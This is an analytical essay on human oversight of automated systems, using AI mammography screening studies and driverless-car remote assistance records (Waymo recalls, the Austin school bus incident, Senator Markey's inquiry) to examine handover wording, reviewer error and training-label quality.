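In studies of past scans, some cancers received low scores. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, 53% of scans scored 5 or less, and these included seven cancers, or 10.3% of those found. Leaving these scans unread would have missed all seven, six of which a panel of radiologists judged to be clearly visible. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, a later study of 99,489 Norwegian women, 70.8% of scans scored 7 or less, and these included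 only 21 of 688 cancers, or 3.1%.

Both studies counted only cancers found by screening, so these percentages leave out cancers that the radiologists missed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* also counted interval cancers. The AI gave scores of 5 or less to 1.6% of the cancers found by screening, but to 24.3% of the interval cancers. Counting only the cancers that radiologists catch makes the AI look much safer than it is, because the AI and the radiologists miss some of the same cancers.

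Some of those misses were unavoidable. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, radiologists re-examined the scans of 429 women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 60.6% of them. If a scan contains no trace of the cancer, a second reader can't help, and the patient needs a different test. But a third of the 429 scans had received the highest AI score, and two-thirds of those showed signs of cancer in retrospect. Sending high-scoring scans to a second reader could catch some of these cancers.

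### How to put the case to a person

The way a system presents a case can lead the person to repeat its error. For example, if a car misclassifies an ambulance as a van and sends the question "Can I pass the parked van?", the operator may check only whether there is room to pass and accept that the vehicle is a van. A more neutral question would be "What is the vehicle ahead, and is it showing any signals?" The operator would then have to look at the vehicle before learning how the car had classified it.

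Neither MASAI nor *Looks Fine to Me* compared ways of wording a question, so the evidence for neutral wording is indirect. In the coding experiment, some participants asked the agent to "check" its work without naming a risk to examine. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the code ignored capital letters, tested that requirement and found that the code failed. A specific question works well when somebody knows which risk to ask about. When nobody knows the risk, an open question about the scene is probably safer, although it takes longer to answer.

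Showing people the raw evidence first gives them a chance to form their own view. MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's overall score from the start but were told to turn on its marks only after reading the scan. This matters because the marks can be in the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers and found that the AI's marks matched the site of the cancer in 16 cases and were elsewhere in 11.

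The radiologists had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of AI scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group. This shows that trained people can reject a machine's alarms. Whether they also resist being reassured by a low score can't be determined from this result, because nobody compared how they read the same low-scoring scans with and without the score.

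A second reader helps most when the two people are likely to miss different things. In MASAI's standard group, two radiologists read each scan, and screening still missed about 26% of the cancers, many of which were probably invisible at the time. A second remote operator should therefore have a different view of the scene from the first, if possible. Hiding the first operator's answer from the second would also stop the second from repeating the first's mistake.

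It may also help to ask people how thoroughly they checked. In the coding experiment, participants' average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the silent defect, but they rated their own thoroughness an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they had fixed it and 3.49 when they hadn't. The rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating, so a company would need several answers from each reviewer before using the ratings to decide which cases need another look.

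Feedback on results may also help. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did about as many extra checks as before but interpreted the results better. Practice could explain part of the improvement, since every participant received the feedback.

### When wrong answers become training data

A mistaken answer does more harm if the system is trained on it. Suppose a car hands over 100 cases in which it has mistaken an ambulance for a van, and people wrongly approve driving on in 61 of them, the failure rate in the coding experiment. A network trained to match these answers will tend towards giving "drive on" a probability of 61%, so the retrained car will still choose the wrong action and the handovers will not have corrected its blind spot. If people wrongly approved driving on in 95 cases,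 the car would choose it with 95% confidence.

When several people label the same case, occasional random mistakes do less damage if the right answer still has a clear majority, and statistical methods such as Dawid–Skene can often discount them. These methods can't easily discount a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because they treat agreement among the labels as evidence that the labels are right.

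When dangerous cases are rare, people's false alarms are also a problem. Suppose people label 100,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. They recognize 80 of the dangerous cases and wrongly label 1% of the safe ones, or 999 cases, as dangerous. Only about 7% of the "dangerous" labels are right, even though people labeled about 99% of all cases correctly. A system trained on these labels could learn to stop for harmless things.

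The best protection is to label cases by what eventually happened instead of by the reviewer's opinion. MASAI's researchers confirmed cancers through pathology reports and used later diagnoses to find those that screening had missed. If they had treated every woman who wasn't recalled as healthy, about 20% of the cancers in the AI group would have been mislabeled. An AI system trained on those labels would have learned to give low scores to the cancers that radiologists overlook. Waiting for outcomes took two years in this case, and in driving, a wrong answer may leave no record if nothing is in the car's way.

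## Incident reports and remote assistance records from driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis send questions to people every day, in traffic and with passengers aboard. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how their remote assistance works. His office published the replies in one file, which begins with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a driverless truck company, and includes a letter from Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations. These letters, recall filings and accident investigations describe handovers on real roads, though the companies wrote many of the documents.

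### How a Waymo car gets help

When the software in a Waymo car finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a question to a remote agent trained to answer that type of question. The agents do not watch the cars for mistakes. According to McNamara, the software may send a question even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check. But it still has to detect some ambiguity, so an undetected blind spot will not trigger a question.

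Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean or occupied, while others are about how to get around an obstacle. The software keeps control of the car while it waits for an agent's reply, and it can reject the reply. In one video that McNamara links to, a car delays taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. He also writes that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. The software can therefore send a question without a person ever checking the decision.

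McNamara links to videos of the agents' tools instead of describing what agents see. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tells the senator that its staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned actions. Motional's staff use the car's exterior cameras and sensors, and remote staff at both companies cannot see anything the sensors miss.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, which together drove over 4 million miles a week. If the driving were spread evenly over the week, each agent would cover about 340 miles of driving per hour. About half the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in the Philippines. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a team based entirely in the United States handles more complex tasks, such as coordinating with emergency services.

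A signal between car and agent typically takes 150 milliseconds one way for the US centres and 250 for those abroad. McNamara gives the average time from question to answer only as "a matter of seconds". At 15 metres per second, a car travels less than 4 metres in 250 milliseconds but 75 metres in five seconds, so the agent's distance from the car matters much less than the time the agent takes to read and answer the question.

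The table compares the seven companies, using their letters and the senator's findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

| Company | Where helpers work | One-way signal delay | Can a helper drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | No |
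| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | No, but a helper can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats these delays as a serious risk, citing research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research is about people who steer a car remotely, but most of these helpers only give advice. The bigger problem is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often helpers step in, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the handover rate.

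McNamara argues that the raw number of requests isn't important, because the software settles most of them itself. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant together are acceptably safe. Judging that requires knowing both how many requests there are and what share of them people answer wrongly. Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time, but McNamara's letter gives no results for either. He does cite a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which checked the programme's training and practices against an industry guide. Following good procedures is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often agents answer wrongly.

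### Cases with no recorded question

In the best-known early failure, an Uber test car in automated mode, with an operator at the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other object. With each switch it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The operator had been looking at a phone. The switching suggests that the software's confidence was not steadily high, and a monitor could have treated it as a warning.

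In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. It stopped, then dragged her along the street while trying to pull over. In its recall filing, Cruise attributed the dragging to software that had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The software acted on this mistake, but that doesn't reveal what probability it had assigned to a side impact. *A stalled Waymo brought Kamala Harris’ motorcade to a halt in SF* (The San Francisco Standard, 2024) lists the dragging among the incidents that led to Cruise losing its permit in the city.

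On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that the manufacturer fills in, Waymo states that the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at a lower speed. The flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026). A better detector would have made little difference, because the software had already detected the water but responded too weakly. The filing doesn't mention a request to a remote agent or give the software's confidence that the car could get through.

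On November 6, 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In this manoeuvre, also called a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, for example while a crew clears debris. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the patrol car. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), several officers had to block the Waymo car with their vehicles before it stayed back. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. Neither account establishes whether the car asked an agent for help, so the incident may instead belong with the failures of human advice.

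Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the DMV's main stated reason was that the cars kept entering active construction zones, though it also mentioned the roadblock. Three cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5.

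Waymo recalled its cars because they could drive into closed freeway construction zones. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that a car might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, fail to recognize the construction zone, or both. The first fault requires a change to the software's priorities, while the second is a perception failure in which the software's confidence may well be high, though the filing gives no figure. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day, but these perception failures are common to all cars running the same software.

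A crash on May 8, 2026, involved something close to aliasing. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes how a car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to, and crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. With the officer hidden, the camera image could look much like that of any clear junction, and only a memory of the signal would distinguish the two situations. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain an officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. The sensors had supplied the necessary information, so the problem could be fixed in software.

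### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area.

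The software did what a cautious designer would want, and each question was probably reasonable by itself, but too many cars sent the same one.

Suppose ten agents serve 1,000 cars, each car requests help every two hours on average, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The agents can answer 20 requests a minute but receive about eight, or about four every half minute. If the requests are independent, ten or more will arrive in only about 1% of half-minutes, so hardly any car has to wait.

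Suppose the power fails in a district where 300 of the cars are driving. Each car reaches a dark signal after every five minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. If every request got an immediate 30-second answer, these cars would send about 55 requests a minute, nearly three times what the desk can handle. Even if the agents ignore the other 700 cars, they can release only 20 cars a minute, so each of the 300 gets an answer once every 15 minutes. Each car drives for five of those minutes and waits for ten, so about 200 cars are stopped at junctions at any moment.

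The company would need 28 agents to keep up, but 18 of them would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day. Adding agents is also a clumsy solution because all the questions have the same cause. If a message about the power cut let the cars resolve nine out of ten questions without an agent, the 300 cars would send only about six questions a minute, and the original ten agents could handle them.

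Waymo chose a similar remedy, announcing an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The drawback is that people will check fewer crossings. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show how safe this is, because Waymo didn't give the number of failures. A sensible compromise would be to have people review a random sample of crossings afterwards, when nobody is waiting for the answer.

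What a car does while it waits for help also matters, because a car stopped in the middle of a junction can itself be a hazard. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull safely off the freeway if no helper responds. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections during the power cut and blocking emergency vehicles, a more serious account than Waymo's own. School Bus Fleet also reports that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car.

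### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on a road in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events from video:

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
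2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human driver passed the bus.
5. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car had behaved correctly until the agent answered. It had stopped and sent the agent a relevant question, so this was a case of uncertainty that the software had detected, not a confident error.

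Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds, so the distance to the Philippines was not a factor. An ordinary signal delay is also unlikely to explain the answer, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove on. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No".

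The wording of the question may have made a mistake harder to spot. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. Separate questions about the vehicle and its lights would have shown which part of the software's interpretation the agent was rejecting. If the agent had agreed that the vehicle was a school bus, the software could have compared the answer about the lights with its own camera images.

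The software could also have given the answer less weight. Suppose it had put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and that agents get such questions wrong 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%.

If passing an active school bus has a loss of 100 and asking again a loss of 2, the software should ask a second person or wait. A second "No" would reduce the chance that the bus is active to about 2.4% if the two people's errors are independent. That is doubtful if both see the same unclear image. These probabilities are invented, and the NTSB hasn't reported how Waymo's software weighed the agent's answer.

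All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. The software can check some advice against sensor data and, for example, reject a path that a cyclist is about to cross. But if the software requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene, it has little basis for detecting a wrong answer.

### What the recalls changed

The Austin mistake came after Waymo had recalled its cars for passing school buses. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about one such incident. In a letter to Waymo, the agency said a car had approached a stopped bus from a side street and passed in front of it.

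Waymo traced part of the problem to an interaction between two features. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, a car that had stopped for a school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Because the update introduced this error, miles driven on earlier software could not have revealed it.

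The first known event was on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. Eight weeks is quick for a repair, and a fleet that shares software can receive a correction all at once. Waymo knew of 12 citations from the fault, none involving a collision. It decided in early December to declare a recall, although the cars already had the new software.

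The violations continued. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district had listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure they would obey the law. The update took 12 days to reach every car, so some of the early violations may have involved cars that didn't have it yet, but that can't explain the January 12 incident or another on January 14.

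In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the update. But the period after the update was also much longer, at about a year, compared with the eight weeks between the first known event and the update's completion. Even if the repair had halved the weekly number of violations, about three-quarters of them would still have happened in the later period, ignoring school holidays. To judge the repair, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it.

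The record on construction zones is clearer:

- **May 18–19, 2026.** Seven cars enter closed lanes, and Waymo restricts freeway driving.
- **July.** Waymo files the recall report and returns cars to freeways with new software.
- **October 1 to November 6.** Eight more cars enter closed freeway lanes.
- **November 6.** Waymo narrows where and when its cars may use freeways.
- **November 9.** Three more cars enter a construction zone.
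- **November 10–11.** Waymo adds further restrictions, and California bars its driverless cars from freeways.
- **November 19.** Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 cars for closed lanes, and another for hand signals at junctions.

The counts for October and November come from press accounts of the recall filings, such as Tiền Phong's. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV stressed that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective actions. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reasonably concludes that the July changes had not fully solved the problem.

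In November, Waymo had not finished a fix for closed lanes, so it stopped freeway service nationwide. It had responded to the flood similarly by keeping cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Such restrictions are like turning off a classifier's predictions for groups where it has proved unreliable. They work without a full understanding of the error, but the excluded area must cover the whole blind spot. The restriction of November 6 evidently did not, since three cars entered a construction zone three days later. Flood restrictions have the same weakness. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

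The hand-signal recall addressed a narrower fault. Waymo began updating the cars in mid-September and finished on November 6. It had identified only one crash from this fault, so a few weeks without another would be weak evidence that the update works.

Ordinary remote assistance can also improve the software without a recall. Motional told the senator that plans its helpers have reviewed can become training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, a drop Motional attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. This is an encouraging sign that some handovers are becoming unnecessary, but the share would also have fallen if other kinds of request had become more common.

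### The crash record

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. McNamara writes that in their first 127 million driverless miles, the cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Axios quotes the company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as saying that injury crashes involving pedestrians were 12 times less common, a reduction of about 92%.

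Both comparisons come from Waymo. As an outside check, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Crashes in Los Angeles had tripled the year before because Waymo had put more cars on the road. The analysis supports the claim that the cars are improving, but it compares them with their own past, not with human drivers.

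Most of the incidents described here caused no crash, so the crash record hardly reflects them. The 12 citations for passing school buses and the 11 recent entries into closed lanes add nothing to a count of injuries. Waymo points out that its cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while passing a school bus. That may have prevented injuries, but it was the only protection left. BGR reports that in one Austin incident, a pupil was still in the road when the car went past.

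Fleet size also affects how many failures appear in the record. At 4 million miles a week, a failure that happens once in a million miles will occur about four times a week. News reports can therefore be frequent even if the cars are much safer per mile than human drivers.

Human drivers are also a poor standard around school buses. School Bus Fleet cites a survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes in a year, and five human drivers passed the bus in Austin on January 12. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall. But the recall report gives no rates for people or Waymo's cars, so it doesn't show which is more likely to pass a stopped bus.

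### What the records leave out

These cases came to light because somebody noticed them. The bus in Austin had cameras to catch drivers who ignore its stop arms, and a video of the rolling roadblock spread on social media. A car that misreads a scene on an empty road may leave no witness, and its software won't report an error it didn't detect. A missed ambulance might appear in Waymo's logs as an uneventful drive past a white van. There is therefore no count of such silent errors.

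Incident reports also leave out most successful handovers. If a remote agent stops a car from entering a construction zone, there is no crash or citation to report. The Austin case shows that an agent can be wrong, but not how often. An error rate of one in 100 similar questions would have very different implications for the design than one in 100,000.

Companies also choose much of what the public learns. Waymo publishes safety data and does not ask NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions secret, but it treats detailed incident logs and the number of cars per agent as trade secrets. *California Suspends GM's Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks* (Dnistran, 2023) reports that California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 partly because the DMV believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

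The NTSB's account of the Austin incident is preliminary and may change, and the agency has not determined a probable cause. The NTSB and NHTSA are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The recall reports on school buses, flooding and construction zones explain what the cars did, but none gives the probability the software assigned to its choice. Investigators could settle whether these were confident errors by publishing that probability for each decision, along with any question the car sent and the answer it received.
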